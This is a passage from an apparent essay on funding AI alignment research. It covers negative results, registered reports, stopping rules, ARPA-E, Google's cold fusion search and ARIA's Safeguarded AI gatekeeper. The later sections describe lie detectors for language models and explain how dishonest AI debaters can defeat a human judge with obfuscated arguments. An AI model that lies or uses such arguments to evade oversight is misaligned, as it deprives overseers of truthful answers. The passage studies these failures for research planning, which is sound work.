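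These conditions make a project more expensive. *Rethinking Image Processing for the Age of AI* (2026) observes that a convincing negative result often needs stronger controls and more careful reasoning than a small improvement does. So a funder who wants instructive failures should expect to pay for controls that will look wasteful if the project succeeds.

### Google's search for cold fusion

In 1989 the chemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature. They had passed a current through palladium in heavy water, which contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The apparatus gave off more heat than they could explain chemically. Other laboratories failed to reproduce the result, and most physicists lost interest within months.

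A few groups kept reporting positive results. Their supporters could say that the failed replications had not created the right conditions, while sceptics could say that the successful ones had measured heat badly. Neither side had an experiment that the other accepted as a fair test.

In 2015, Google funded a new search for cold fusion. According to Physics World's *‘Cold case’ of cold fusion reopened by Google-funded scientists* (2019), it spent $10 million on a team of about 30 researchers, who worked so discreetly that some members of the lead scientist's own laboratory didn't know about the project. Greshko (2019), in *Cold fusion remains elusive—but these scientists may revive the quest*, reports that the researchers agreed from the beginning to publish all their results, even if they found nothing. In *Nature* in 2019, the lead scientist, Curtis Berlinguette of the University of British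 Columbia, and his colleagues described how they had tested three of the main claims made by cold fusion's supporters.

| Claim | What the team did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Palladium gives off excess heat once it holds more than 0.875 hydrogen atoms per palladium atom | Tried several dozen times to load palladium with that much hydrogen | Passed the threshold only twice |
| Certain metal powders give off over 10% excess heat when heated in hydrogen | Tested 420 samples over 16 months | No sign of excess heat |
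| Driving deuterium into a palladium wire with pulses of electricity produces tritium, a by-product of fusion | Ran the experiment for up to several weeks at a time | No extra tritium |

The team found no evidence of cold fusion in any of the three experiments, but only the powder experiment was a strong test. Existing instruments could easily give false readings at such high temperatures and pressures, so the researchers built four identical calorimeters, devices that measure heat. They planned to test each set of conditions in all four, which would give them a 98% chance of detecting excess heat of about 9%. A null result would therefore be roughly 50 times as likely without such an excess as with one. They also ran control experiments before and after every sample to check that the calorimeters were stable.

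Their measurements ruled out an excess of more than about 8% in the conditions they tried. They could have missed a smaller effect, and they conceded that the effect might need conditions they hadn't tried.

The palladium experiment was inconclusive because the team could rarely get the metal to hold as much hydrogen as the claim requires. Berlinguette explains in Discover's *What Is Cold Fusion?* that palladium holding that much hydrogen is unstable, so it is hard to keep steady long enough to measure reliably. The researchers also found errors in the usual ways of measuring how much hydrogen the metal holds, so some earlier experimenters may have wrongly thought they had passed the threshold.

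A lie detector's failure on a sincerely mistaken model shows little about the detector, just as a failed cold fusion experiment shows little if the palladium absorbed too little deuterium. The team needs to check first that the model gives the right answer when it has no reason to lie.

The tritium experiment had something close to a positive control. Its detectors picked up neutrons from ordinary fusion, which physicists expect to happen occasionally at the energies involved, so the team knew that its apparatus could produce and detect fusion. But the researchers measured tritium separately, so the neutrons didn't prove that they would have noticed a small amount of it. According to Greshko, they also made the unplanned discovery that fusion occurred 100 to 160 times as often as they expected, though it was still extremely rare.

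By May 2019 the search had also produced ten peer-reviewed papers and three preprints. The team developed a better way of measuring hydrogen in palladium with X-rays, and it released its calorimeter design and analysis software for anyone to use. It also learned that hydrogen tends to enter palladium nanoparticles at their corners, which could matter for energy storage and catalysis. According to The New World, a later paper in *Nature* vindicated the researchers, who had always argued that hydrogen in palladium was worth studying even if cold fusion wasn't real.

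But those 13 publications cost about $770,000 each, and a funder could probably have bought the same materials science for less by asking for it. By-products have some value when a search fails, but almost any well-equipped team will produce them, so they are weak evidence that the search was a good idea.

The *Nature* paper called continued scepticism justified but said that cold fusion needed more investigation before anyone could rule it out, which could encourage believers. The null result also gave committed readers little reason to give up, because it left the best-known claim almost untested. The Breakthrough Institute's *Fusion Runs Hot and Cold* is by a member of an MIT team that later studied cold fusion with government money. The writer had regarded cold fusion as pseudoscience, discovered the field through the *Nature* paper, and came to think that academics had been wrong about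 it for over three decades.

### ARPA-E's attempt to settle the question

ARPA-E's call for proposals, *Exploratory Topics* (2022), offered about $10 million for projects of up to 30 months on "low-energy nuclear reactions", the name most cold fusion researchers now prefer. ARPA-E wanted to know whether the field deserved to continue or conclusively showed no promise.

Applicants had to state specific hypotheses and explain how their experiment related to earlier published evidence. They also had to say which variables they would control, which they couldn't, and how they would keep the chance of an inconclusive result low. To count as convincing evidence, signs of a nuclear reaction had to stand out from both the background and the control experiments with over 99.7% confidence. Heat alone was not enough evidence. Teams could spend no more than 10% of their budget measuring it, and had to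 look for neutrons or other products that chemistry can't create.

ARPA-E also capped the energy teams could supply at 500 electronvolts per particle. Google's tritium experiment would not have qualified, because it produced ordinary fusion by firing in faster particles.

Two of ARPA-E's conditions are especially useful for alignment funders. Each experimental team needed someone with first-hand knowledge of an earlier experiment of the same kind, so believers couldn't later complain that outsiders had done it wrong. ARPA-E also funded separate "capability teams" to make measurements for the experimental teams, and nobody could belong to both. An alignment funder could have the inventor of a lie detector help set up the test while another group writes the test statements and keeps them secret until the detector is finished.

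The call defined what would count as evidence for the effect but set no matching standard for evidence against it. A team that sees nothing above the background has shown little unless it also says how large a signal it would have detected. ARPA-E did ask the capability teams how sensitive their instruments were, so somebody could work this out afterwards, but a limit agreed beforehand would have been harder to dispute. Applicants also had to be willing to submit their findings to leading journals. This is a weaker promise than the Google team's agreement to publish everything, because leading journals may not want a null result.

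The agency announced eight awards in February 2023, according to Nuclear News' *ARPA-E picks eight teams to prove—or debunk—low-energy nuclear reactions* (2023). ARPA-E's *Low Energy Nuclear Reactions Project Descriptions* (2025) shows how it divided the $10 million. MIT received the largest award, $2 million, to look for neutrons and unusual isotopes when a laser stimulates metals filled with hydrogen. Amphionic, a small company, received the smallest, about $296,000, to vary the size and spacing of palladium particles. The University of Michigan received $902,000 to measure radiation for exploratory experiments and $1.1 million for an experiment on excess heat. The projects were due to finish by about the end of 2025, but it is unclear what they concluded.

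Jennifer Gerbi, who approved the programme as ARPA-E's acting director, had hoped to answer the question "once and for all". In *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking* (Issues in Science and Technology), she argues that good evidence of a dead end helps other projects, and that a project only really fails if nobody passes on its lessons. By that standard, ARPA-E's eight projects still need a clear public account of what they ruled out.

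### Null results that nobody writes up

Negative results go unpublished partly because researchers don't report them and partly because journals don't want them. *HARK Side of Deep Learning* notes that in machine learning it is hard to tell how much each contributes. In the social sciences, Franco, Malhotra and Simonovits (2014) could tell, because they had a list of every experiment run by one American programme. The programme chooses proposals competitively and then carries out the surveys, so the studies had all passed the same review and used similar methods.

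Among 221 of these studies, strong results were 40 percentage points more likely than null results to be published, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Researchers never wrote up about 65% of the null results, and only about 20% reached a journal. Null results that were written up had a roughly 60% chance of publication, close to the 65% for strong results.

Researchers probably wrote up their most publishable null results, so the rest might have been published less often if submitted. But most of the null results that went unpublished were lost before any journal saw a paper. A funder can act at that stage even without influence over journals, because it is still paying the researchers or has only just stopped.

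Journals have their own remedy, the registered report. Researchers submit their question and methods, and reviewers decide whether to accept the paper before anyone knows the results. If the journal accepts the plan and the researchers follow it, the journal publishes whatever they find.

Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap may reflect the choice of topic, since researchers often use registered reports to repeat studies that they doubt. But even among registered reports on original questions, the figure was only about 50%. Psychologists probably don't guess right 96% of the time, so the gap is good evidence that ordinary publication hides or reshapes many failures.

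An alignment funder already judges a question and a method before the results exist, which is half of what the journal does. To do the other half, it would only have to promise to publish the outcome of every plan it funds, on its own website if necessary.

### Where machine learning researchers publish failures

Machine learning researchers have fewer places to publish a failure than a success. Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that reviewers treat a higher benchmark score as a substitute for scientific value, so researchers avoid ideas that might not produce one. They distinguish new methods that fail to beat existing ones from existing methods that turn out to be worse than people thought, and journals and conferences are more willing to publish the second kind of result. For example, a 1994 paper explained why an early type of network had trouble learning from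 long sequences, which led to a design that overcame the problem.

Reports of new methods failing mostly appear at workshops. The NeurIPS conference has hosted one called I Can't Believe It's Not Better!, whose 2023 edition covered failures of large general-purpose models, and language researchers have the Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP. Other venues have not lasted as well. Karl and colleagues report that an online journal for negative results had seen little activity in recent years, and that a 2011 special issue had no follow-up.

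One proposal from Karl and colleagues resembles a registered report. Researchers would first submit their idea and experimental design without results, and reviewers would use these to make an initial decision. The reviewers would later see the results and check that the work was sound. Karl and colleagues also want more funding for replication, and suggest that researchers whose methods fail should explain why or, if they can't, say whether the reason is worth finding out.

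A method may fail only because of a programming error or poor tuning. Successes can also be artefacts, for instance of carefully chosen data, but they are easier to check. Another team can run the code for a successful method and see it work, whereas rerunning the code for a failed one may only repeat the same error. Workshops that publish failures should therefore insist on positive controls, which few papers about successes need.

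A team can also post its failure on arXiv, the server where most machine learning researchers share papers before review, though this has been slightly harder since October 2026, when arXiv began limiting each person to two new papers a month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while the server's staff improve their moderation tools. arXiv received 40,363 submissions that September, almost twice as many as two years earlier, and AI tools are driving much of the increase.

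The limit applies only to whoever submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, expects large collaborations to get round it by taking turns to submit. Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science on record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have, and notes that rejected papers also count towards the limit.

Most alignment teams will never reach the posting limit. But a researcher who runs dozens of cheap experiments with AI agents may have to choose what to post, and will probably choose the successes. It would be better to report the failures together in one paper, or in a database the funder maintains. Few people would want to read a separate paper on each of the 221 methods that agents proposed for reducing sycophancy in the study described earlier.

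AI agents might read grantees' failure reports. *Negative Knowledge as Failure-aware Shared Memory for AutoResearch* (2026) describes an agent that was given three wave-simulation problems. It solved none of them without help, one with a record of methods that had worked on a similar problem, and all three with a record of failures. Three problems are too few to prove much, but the failure records are still a good model for grantees. They showed where each method broke, what to change next and which alternatives to avoid, which made them far more useful than a list of titles marked "failed" would have been.

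### What the funder can pay for

People looking for their next job have little reason to write a good report just because the funder asks for one. The funder can give them more reason by paying for the report or attaching conditions to the grant. The table gives rough costs for the $1 million pilot, assuming it lasts a year and spends about $83,000 a month.

| Condition | Cost | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
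| Two extra paid months for writing up | About $167,000 | Delays the team's next project |
| Last 10% of the grant paid on a complete report, whatever the result | No extra grant money, but $2,400 for two days of expert review | Small teams may run short of cash |
| Two weeks to register a plan | About $40,000 | Delays the first test and may discourage changes |
| Private report where publication would be dangerous | A few days of an expert's time | Few people learn from it or can check it |

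The paid writing period is easy to justify, despite its apparent cost, if other funders are considering the same idea. In the earlier example with two other funders, it is worth $80,000 to raise the chance that both hear about the pilot and act on it by one percentage point. The two months would pay for themselves if they raised that chance by just over 2 points. If nobody else is interested, a short report and well-organised files are enough.

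The extra months of funding should be available after a success as well, or the team will have a financial reason to call its result a failure. They also have to come before people's contracts end, because once a researcher has left for an AI company, the funding won't recover details that nobody wrote down. It helps if the team writes up each experiment as it finishes.

Holding back a final payment costs less, but the money usually goes to an institution, not to the person who knows what went wrong. Withholding payment therefore works best with a small organisation, where the same people do the research and worry about the budget. The payment should depend on whether the team ran the agreed controls and handed over its records. Someone competent has to read the final report, because otherwise a team that did very little could collect the money by submitting any document with that title.

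Registration takes less work when AI agents write the plans, as Chen and colleagues' agents did. For a human team, most of the work is choosing the threshold. That work is worthwhile if it reveals that the planned test couldn't have changed anybody's mind.

Some failures are dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a safeguard broke could help people remove it from open-weight models, and a failed alignment method may still speed up AI capabilities. In these cases, the team could send a private report to the funder and a few outside experts. This is better than keeping the work entirely secret, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute did with much of its research, but it loses most of the benefit of publishing. ARPA-E had a similar problem with commercial secrets. A capability team working with several groups could not share one group's data with another without written permission,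 even if both were making the same mistake.

When a project's full results would be dangerous to release, the funder can often still publish which assumption failed and leave out the dangerous instructions. Before the project starts, the funder should set the rule for when a report can stay private, and let someone outside the team apply it. Otherwise, a team that is embarrassed by its results may claim they are too dangerous to release.

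### Room to explore

The main objection to registered predictions is that they commit researchers to a plan when they know least about the problem. A team that notices something odd in the second month should follow it up, but may not if its final payment depends on the original test. Karl and colleagues think this need for flexibility is one reason registering plans in advance has not caught on in machine learning.

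Google's search for cold fusion supports the objection. The researchers took several months to decide which experiments to run, and then had to invent better instruments. Precise predictions made at the first meeting would have been worthless. They also weren't looking for one of their most interesting findings, a surprisingly high rate of ordinary fusion.

But they could still set a threshold for the powder experiment once they understood their calorimeters. An alignment team can do the same by exploring freely at first and registering only the test that will decide whether the idea gets more money. It has to keep some data or models untouched for that test, because a detector will look better than it is on examples used to design it. The team can publish anything else it finds, as long as it says which results it predicted and which it found while exploring.

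Some projects should not have to register anything. A three-month exploratory project may end before the team knows what a fair test would be, and a mathematician looking for a new theory of how AI systems form goals has no accuracy score to predict. If a funder requires a threshold, it will get more proposals about questions that happen to have one. For this kind of work, the funder should ask only for good records and an account of what the researchers tried and why they gave it up.

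### A model clause

The following clause is for an invented one-year, $500,000 study of whether language models have an internal signature of lying that is the same across topics.

The team will train its detectors on three models' lies about history and geography. By the end of month four, and before its main test, it will register the prediction that the detectors will correctly sort an average of at least 85% of the models' statements about medicine and law into lies and honest answers. An outside group will write 1,000 test statements for each model, half of them lies, and keep them secret until the test. An average below 65% will count against a shared signature of lying, and the team will report anything from 65% to just under 85% as inconclusive. The test will count only if each model answers at least 95% of the underlying questions correctly when told to be honest, and if the team's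 method finds a faint signature that the outside group has planted in a fourth model. The team will call the detectors useful only if they beat a program that reads just the written answers by at least five percentage points, after it has spent equal time and computing power tuning each. It may change these terms or withdraw the test before it sees the test results, if it records the date and the reason. It will keep its code, data, random seeds and logs of every run, including abandoned ones. The funder will pay for six more weeks of writing, and will release the last $50,000 when an outside reviewer confirms that the report and records are complete, whatever the result. If the team changes or withdraws the test, a full explanation will satisfy this condition. The team will publish the report within three months of its last experiment unless the reviewer finds that publication would be dangerous.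 In that case the team will send it privately to the funder and two outside experts, publish a notice of which assumption failed, and ask the reviewer to reconsider after six months.

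## When to stop a project

A team can agree on what result would count against its idea, get that result, and still ask for another six months. Someone then has to decide whether to stop the project. A funder that makes long grants and tolerates failure may face that decision once in five years, while ARPA-E faces it every quarter.

### How ARPA-E supervises its projects

After ARPA-E chooses a proposal, the programme director and the team negotiate a budget, an end date and a list of technical milestones. According to the National Academies, awards in the agency's first six years averaged $2.3 million and were planned to last between six months and four years.

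The team then reports every quarter and reviews its data with the director, who also visits the laboratory. The National Academies found that each project in SWITCHES, a programme to develop better transistors for electrical equipment, had at least ten such contacts a year with the director's staff.

Each quarter the director rates the project. Green means it is on track, yellow means it has missed milestones but can recover, and red means it has missed a critical "go/no-go" milestone and may not recover. After a yellow or red rating, the director tries to find out what went wrong before acting. If a milestone was too ambitious, the director may lower, postpone or drop it. If the team is meeting its milestones easily, the director may make the later ones harder. The director can also change the budget or the end date, or recommend ending the project.

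| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

About a third of ARPA-E's red projects had a better rating by the following quarter. The agency has no rule that automatically ends a project after, say, two red quarters. The National Academies see this as an advantage, because a team can fall behind for reasons such as its leader's illness. If projects are as likely to recover after two red quarters as after one, about a third of the projects ended by such a rule would have improved in the next quarter. But some of the recoveries may have come from easier milestones, since the director who rates the projects can also change their milestones.

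### How often ARPA-E stops

ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early (about 6%), although 39% of projects were rated red in at least one quarter. Missed milestones were the most common reason for stopping early, and 22 of the 25 were rated red at the end. The SWITCHES program stopped projects more readily, cancelling two of its 14 within two years. These figures cover only the agency's early years. It has now funded more than 1,700 projects, according to E&E News' *Trump funding cuts threaten US energy innovation, National Academies warns*.

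Directors were much more likely to change a project than to end it. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or removed. The share of projects changed is probably higher, because ARPA-E's database didn't reliably record when a director changed only a target or a date. On average, projects gained $200,000 and six months.

ARPA-E stopped 6% of its projects early, well below the 15.5% of appointments that HHMI ended at its first review. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because HHMI was deciding whether to renew people and ARPA-E was deciding whether to interrupt projects that would end anyway. But few teams have lost their projects because of ARPA-E's willingness to stop quickly.

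*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) used ARPA-E's internal data to study how staff chose whether to abandon, shrink or expand a project. Staff changed timelines especially often, and they made changes more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. But Azoulay and colleagues report that projects with good ratings were likely to get bigger budgets, and that expansions of budgets and timelines were more common than cuts. Many of the extra months probably went to teams that had fallen behind.

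A funder that relies on a few big successes should be wary of copying this pattern. Saving the last $1 million of a failing project matters less than finding another $10 million for one that has started to work. A director who spends every quarterly review on struggling projects may miss one that is going well and should be five times as large.

Goldstein and Kearney also found that projects whose budget or timeline was cut produced fewer early results than uncut projects of similar final size. The directors may have correctly identified the weak projects, but the cuts may also have done damage, for instance by leaving a team no time to run the experiments it had spent its first year building equipment for. The comparison can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't establish that the directors cut the right projects.

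### DARPA's changing rules

DARPA has tried both loose and strict supervision. According to Azoulay and colleagues, its director in the 1960s, Jack Ruina, gave managers wide freedom. They could fund unsolicited proposals and carry unspent money into the next year. George Heilmeier, who ran the agency from 1975 to 1977, put more emphasis on milestones and go/no-go reviews. By the 1990s DARPA had gone back to backing good people. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, relied much more on deadlines for go/no-go milestones, and teams that missed them lost their projects.

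Under Tether, the share of DARPA's money that went to academic researchers fell by half, although the agency's total funding stayed about the same. Strict milestones may have put academics off. A professor who has taken on a doctoral student for five years can't easily rely on a contract that might end after one year. But Tether also moved the agency towards research with a military use, which would have favoured companies anyway, so the fall is weak evidence against milestones.

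DARPA required quarterly reports under all these directors. A funder can therefore follow a project closely without threatening to end it, and a team that doesn't fear losing its funding may report its problems more honestly.

Strategic Computing, a DARPA programme that spent about $1 billion on machine intelligence for the armed forces between 1983 and 1993, failed as a whole but left useful research behind. In the late 1980s, new managers cut a large part of its funding because they doubted that AI would deliver much soon. The programme's self-driving land vehicle never entered military service, but Navlab, a sister project at Carnegie Mellon University, survived and influenced later driverless cars. Azoulay and colleagues note that the historians Alex Roland and Philip Shiman, who had rare access to DARPA's archives, emphasise how the programme's managers connected researchers and took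 neglected ideas as far as a proof of concept. A manager who judged the computer vision work only by whether the army got its vehicle would have stopped Navlab too.

### Money already spent

Funders often continue a failing project because they have already spent so much on it. This is the sunk cost fallacy. That money is gone whatever they decide, so they should compare only the remaining cost with what finishing the project is likely to achieve.

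Suppose the funder from the earlier example has spent half of its $20 million on lie detectors when a test fails and the chance of success drops to 20%. Finishing would cost another $10 million and, because success would still be worth $60 million, have an expected value of $12 million. The funder should finish if the money has no other use, even though it would never have started a $20 million programme at those odds.

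But the money usually has another use. If other alignment projects return $1.40 for every dollar, the remaining $10 million would return $14 million elsewhere, and the funder should stop the project.

| Money still to spend | Chance of success needed to continue |
|---|---|
| $20M | 47% |
| $15M | 35% |
| $10M | 23% |
| $5M | 12% |

The same failed test should therefore end the programme when there is $10 million left to spend but not when there is $5 million. A team should run the test most likely to end its project as early as it can, because stopping saves less money with each month that passes. If early failure threatens their funding, teams tend to start with the parts they know will work, and by the time they reach the doubtful part, stopping saves little.

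A stopping rule is a condition, written in advance, under which a project ends or changes course. Having one makes it harder for either side to put off the decision. The rule doesn't have to be automatic. About a third of ARPA-E's red projects soon improved, so a sensible compromise is to end a project that meets the condition unless the director explains in writing why it should continue and what would have to happen by the next review.

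### Easy milestones and awkward decisions

A team whose funding depends on milestones has a good reason to propose easy ones. If it promises a lie detector with 85% accuracy by month six, it can test the detector on crude lies, such as a model's claim that Paris is in Germany, and leave subtle ones for later. The project will appear on track for two quarters without getting much closer to a usable detector.

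ARPA-E's directors have some protection against teams setting easy milestones, because they ask what a team has learned as well as whether it met the target, and can raise later targets that look too easy. Only 9% of projects were green from start to finish, so most teams can't have set themselves trivial milestones. But directors can also manipulate milestones. A director who lowers a target may be responding to new data or may just want to keep a favourite project out of the red. ARPA-E didn't systematically record the reasons for these changes, so outsiders can't tell which happened more often. An alignment funder could avoid this problem by recording its reason each time it changes a milestone.

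Stopping a project can also be awkward. Jennifer Gerbi explains in Issues in Science and Technology that ARPA-E's directors take a personal risk when they close one, because its leader may be a colleague, a former employer or someone they hope to work for next. Grantmakers in alignment research will have this problem more often because the field is so small.

ARPA-E lets directors move money from projects they end to more promising ones. Gerbi thinks this encourages them to end weak projects and makes doing so less painful. It also helps them disregard sunk costs, because a director who can see what else $1 million would pay for is less likely to spend it on a failing project. If a funder takes the savings back into its general budget, its staff have little reason to tell a team that its project is ending.

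About 70% of ARPA-E's projects changed directors at least once, and the National Academies found no relationship between such a change and early termination. This is mildly reassuring, because if directors were very reluctant to close projects they had chosen themselves, projects that passed to a new director should have ended early more often. But with only 25 terminations, the analysis could easily have missed a real difference. New directors may also have had friends on the same teams.

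An alignment funder could ask a grantmaker with no ties to the team to make the final recommendation. A written stopping rule also helps, because the grantmaker can point to a condition the team accepted at the start. Gerbi also advises against telling people "We can't do this". She preferred to say that she was deciding not to do something, and to explain why.

### Stopping the project but keeping the team

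HHMI promises not to judge its researchers early, while ARPA-E says it will end projects that miss their milestones. If Manso is right, ARPA-E's policy should lead to more cautious work.

Azoulay and colleagues reply that under the ARPA model the programme director does most of the exploring. A director who funds ten approaches to the same problem can expect most to fail, and needs the agency to tolerate those failures. Each team only has to give its own approach a fair test. This is a good answer for teams that have already won an award, since a team hired to try an unusual battery material can't easily switch to a safe one. But Ricón's objection still holds, because researchers with the riskiest ideas may never apply.

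A funder can reduce the conflict by ending a failed project and continuing to pay the people who worked on it. A failure can be strong evidence against an idea but weak evidence against the team. The better lie detector pilot had a likelihood ratio of 4 against the idea. With the earlier failure rates of 90% for an excellent researcher and 98% for a weak one, the ratio against the researcher is only 1.09, so the funder should drop the idea long before it stops funding the researcher.

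Moving on quickly from failed ideas can greatly improve a team's chance of success. Suppose testing an idea takes three months and each idea has a 10% chance of working. A team that spends a year on its first idea has a 10% chance of success, while one that drops each failure and tries something new has a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴). The 34% figure is optimistic because teams usually try their best idea first. If each later idea has only a 5% chance, the total is 23%, still more than twice as high as staying with the first idea.

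Researchers with a guaranteed second project may drop the first as soon as it becomes difficult. The guarantee may also be of little use to teams whose skills or equipment suit only one idea, such as a start-up built around a single product. A funder could promise one further attempt on condition that the team tests the first idea properly and reports what it finds. HHMI and ARPA-E don't offer this combination, so their records can't settle how well it would work.

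### Which alignment projects need milestones

Strict milestones suit experiments with quick, clear results. For instance, a team building tamper-resistant safeguards can have another group try to remove them and learn within days or weeks whether they hold. The funder can set a quarterly target and, if the team misses it badly, end that approach but keep funding the team.

The same rule would work badly for a new mathematical theory of how AI systems form goals. Suppose 90% of sound theory programmes have nothing to show after a year, compared with 98% of unsound ones. A funder that ends every programme without a first-year result would end 90% of the sound ones. It would also learn very little, because a programme that started with a 20% chance of being sound still has almost a 19% chance after a year without results.

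Theoretical research can have a stopping rule that doesn't depend on early success. The funder might end a programme if somebody proves that its central conjecture is false, or if an expert reviewer finds after two years that the researchers can't name anything they have ruled out. A counterexample is as clear a reason to stop as a failed safeguard, but nobody can plan when somebody will find one.

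Researchers trying to reverse-engineer a whole network can produce attractive partial results for years without getting closer to a full explanation. The funder could ask the team to use its partial explanation to predict how disabling a particular component will change the model's behaviour. If the predictions are still no better than a simple baseline after several attempts, the team should change its method, even if its diagrams keep getting more detailed.

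All of these projects also need a rule for responding to developments outside the laboratory. Because AI is advancing so fast, reviewers should check every quarter whether the work still matters, as well as whether it is on schedule.

### Safeguarded AI

ARIA's £59 million *Safeguarded AI* programme changed course for this reason. ARIA, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, is a British government body that gives its programme directors a lot of freedom.

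In *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act only after proving it was safe enough. People and AI models would first build a mathematical model of a setting, such as an electricity grid, and define what counts as harm. Another AI model would then search for a proof that the system's chance of causing harm stayed below an agreed limit. A simple, trusted program would check the proof before anyone deployed the system.

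The plan had three parts: developing the mathematical language and software, training AI models to use them, and testing the method in real industries. Dalrymple intended to let each theory researcher start with one or two problems and switch to others every quarter or even every month, which is close to ending the project and keeping the researcher. Dalrymple would judge these researchers partly by how much they built on one another's work. That criterion suits research without early results, but a close group of theorists can meet it for years without making any AI system safer.

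The software teams had a written stopping rule. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), a call for proposals worth £14.2 million, offered three to six teams funding for 27 or 30 months. After 12 months, ARIA would decide whether to continue, redirect or close each project. Before that decision, teams building the core software had to work out in detail what it needed to do, and teams designing the interfaces had to design and test a few. The condition for the core software is easy to check but rather weak, since a team could meet it with an excellent list of requirements for software that nobody can build.

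The biggest change came in the second part, for which ARIA had not yet chosen anyone. It had offered a single £18 million grant, with applications due on 1 October (ARIA, 2025). According to the funding page for *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA had already paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months preparing full proposals. It cancelled the competition shortly before the deadline.

In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple describes how this happened. General-purpose AI models had improved so much faster than expected that they would probably soon have many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop. Dalrymple already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would win, but hadn't realised that ARIA could call off the competition so late. ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they stopped immediately, and the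 chief executive agreed to stop. A programme director can get so used to a schedule that someone less involved has to suggest abandoning it.

Nora Ammann's revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, gives a second reason for the change in strategy. The original programme was meant to help build an international consensus that powerful AI should operate only through gatekeepers, but a timely agreement had become less likely. ARIA moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools. Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, replaced Dalrymple as its director, and Dalrymple stayed on as an adviser.

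ARIA also dropped the planned second round of industrial projects and turned to cybersecurity. It had hoped to demonstrate a safer way of giving people access to powerful AI, but this assumed that developers might not make the riskiest models openly available. ARIA says rapid progress proved that assumption wrong. It has since put £22 million into eight projects that use AI to help prove that software and hardware are secure. Under its current call for similar projects, teams work in eight-week cycles while a separate group tries to break what they build, so they should learn of failures much sooner than the original industrial teams would have.

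None of this shows whether a gatekeeper would work. ARIA stopped because circumstances outside the programme had changed, before any experiment had tested the full idea. Alignment funders can learn that an £18 million plan based on the abilities of current models may be out of date in under two years, but ARIA's decision shouldn't make them much more sceptical of mathematical proofs of safety.

In 2024, ARIA could have written a stopping rule that specified how capable general-purpose models would have to become before special training was a waste of money. In the original plan, it estimated only how soon gatekeepers would have to arrive, and how profitable they would have to be, for countries and companies to adopt them. With such a rule, applicants would have known what could end the competition. The five funded teams were at least paid for their time, but the competition was open to everyone,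 and other applicants may have spent weeks on proposals that ARIA never judged.

The agency was much gentler with the teams it was already funding. It let the first industrial projects run to their planned end, considered extending a few that had done exceptionally well, and left the contracts for the mathematical tools unchanged. Other alignment funders could guarantee a short first phase from the start and make a larger second phase optional. Researchers would know that the funder could not cancel their first attempt, and the funder could still stop before spending most of the money.

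ARIA has been less open about individual projects. Its *Funded projects* marks several theory projects as closed, including Vanessa Kosoy's work on a learning-theoretic approach to AI safety, but gives no reasons. Some may have finished on time. A mathematician considering the same problem can't tell whether the last team solved it, gave up on it or ran out of money. A sentence beside each title would be enough to explain why the project closed.

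## Judging whether a failed project taught anything

A funder should ask for at least a sentence explaining why a project closed. The funder also needs to know whether the failure should change anyone's mind. The team is a poor judge of this, because teams almost always report that their failed projects taught valuable lessons. A reviewer can test that claim with five questions.

1. Was success possible in this test? A lie detector tested on a sincerely mistaken model had no chance.
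2. How much likelier was this failure if the idea is unsound? This is the likelihood ratio, which is close to 1 if a sound idea would probably have failed too.
3. How far does the lesson reach beyond the setting tested? A method that fails on one small model may still work on a large one.
4. Can outsiders check it? They need enough of the data, code or reasoning to find a mistake that the team missed.
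5. Did anyone change what they did? The team might have dropped a method, a funder might have moved its money, or another group might have designed around the problem.

Four well-known alignment projects that fell short of their aims get very different answers.

### AI safety via debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, who now leads Resolution, and two colleagues proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other in front of a human judge. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an AI that submits a large change to a program. A second AI objects that one function will return the wrong value. They argue about smaller and smaller parts of the code until they disagree only about which version of a library is in use. The judge can look that up without understanding the rest. Debaters trained to win will tell the truth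 if lies are harder to defend than to expose.

The original proof that this could work for very hard problems assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, wanted a version that would let people learn anything an AI system knows. They tested it with human debaters and physics questions, and chose judges who reasoned carefully but didn't know much physics. When they found a way for dishonest debaters to win, they changed the rules. For instance, debaters could use a vague word early on and decide later what they had meant by it, so the new rules let an opponent cross-examine the debater's teammate, who had seen the debate only up to the point where the word was used.

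Barnes and Christiano found no rule that stopped a debater from defending a false answer with a long argument that has an error somewhere neither debater knows. The debater picks a claim that would support the answer and has about a 50% chance of being true, then defends that claim in the same way, and so on. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge for codebreakers. An honest debater can use a standard test to prove that the number isn't prime, but the test doesn't reveal its factors. A dishonest debater replies that the number has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. At least one of those claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without factoring the number. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this argument would cause trouble in practice, but as far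 as they could tell, they could construct more convincing ones for every physics question they were studying.

Suppose a false argument has 100 steps and only one is wrong. A judge who checks five steps at random will miss the error 95% of the time. The judge will never find an error in a sound argument, so a clean check is only 1.05 times as likely when the argument is sound as when it is false. The judge would have to check most of the steps to be confident, and debate was supposed to make that unnecessary. Some honest arguments already had about 30 steps when less than half had been written out. A judge who is 99% sure of each of 30 independent steps should be only 74% sure that all of them hold.

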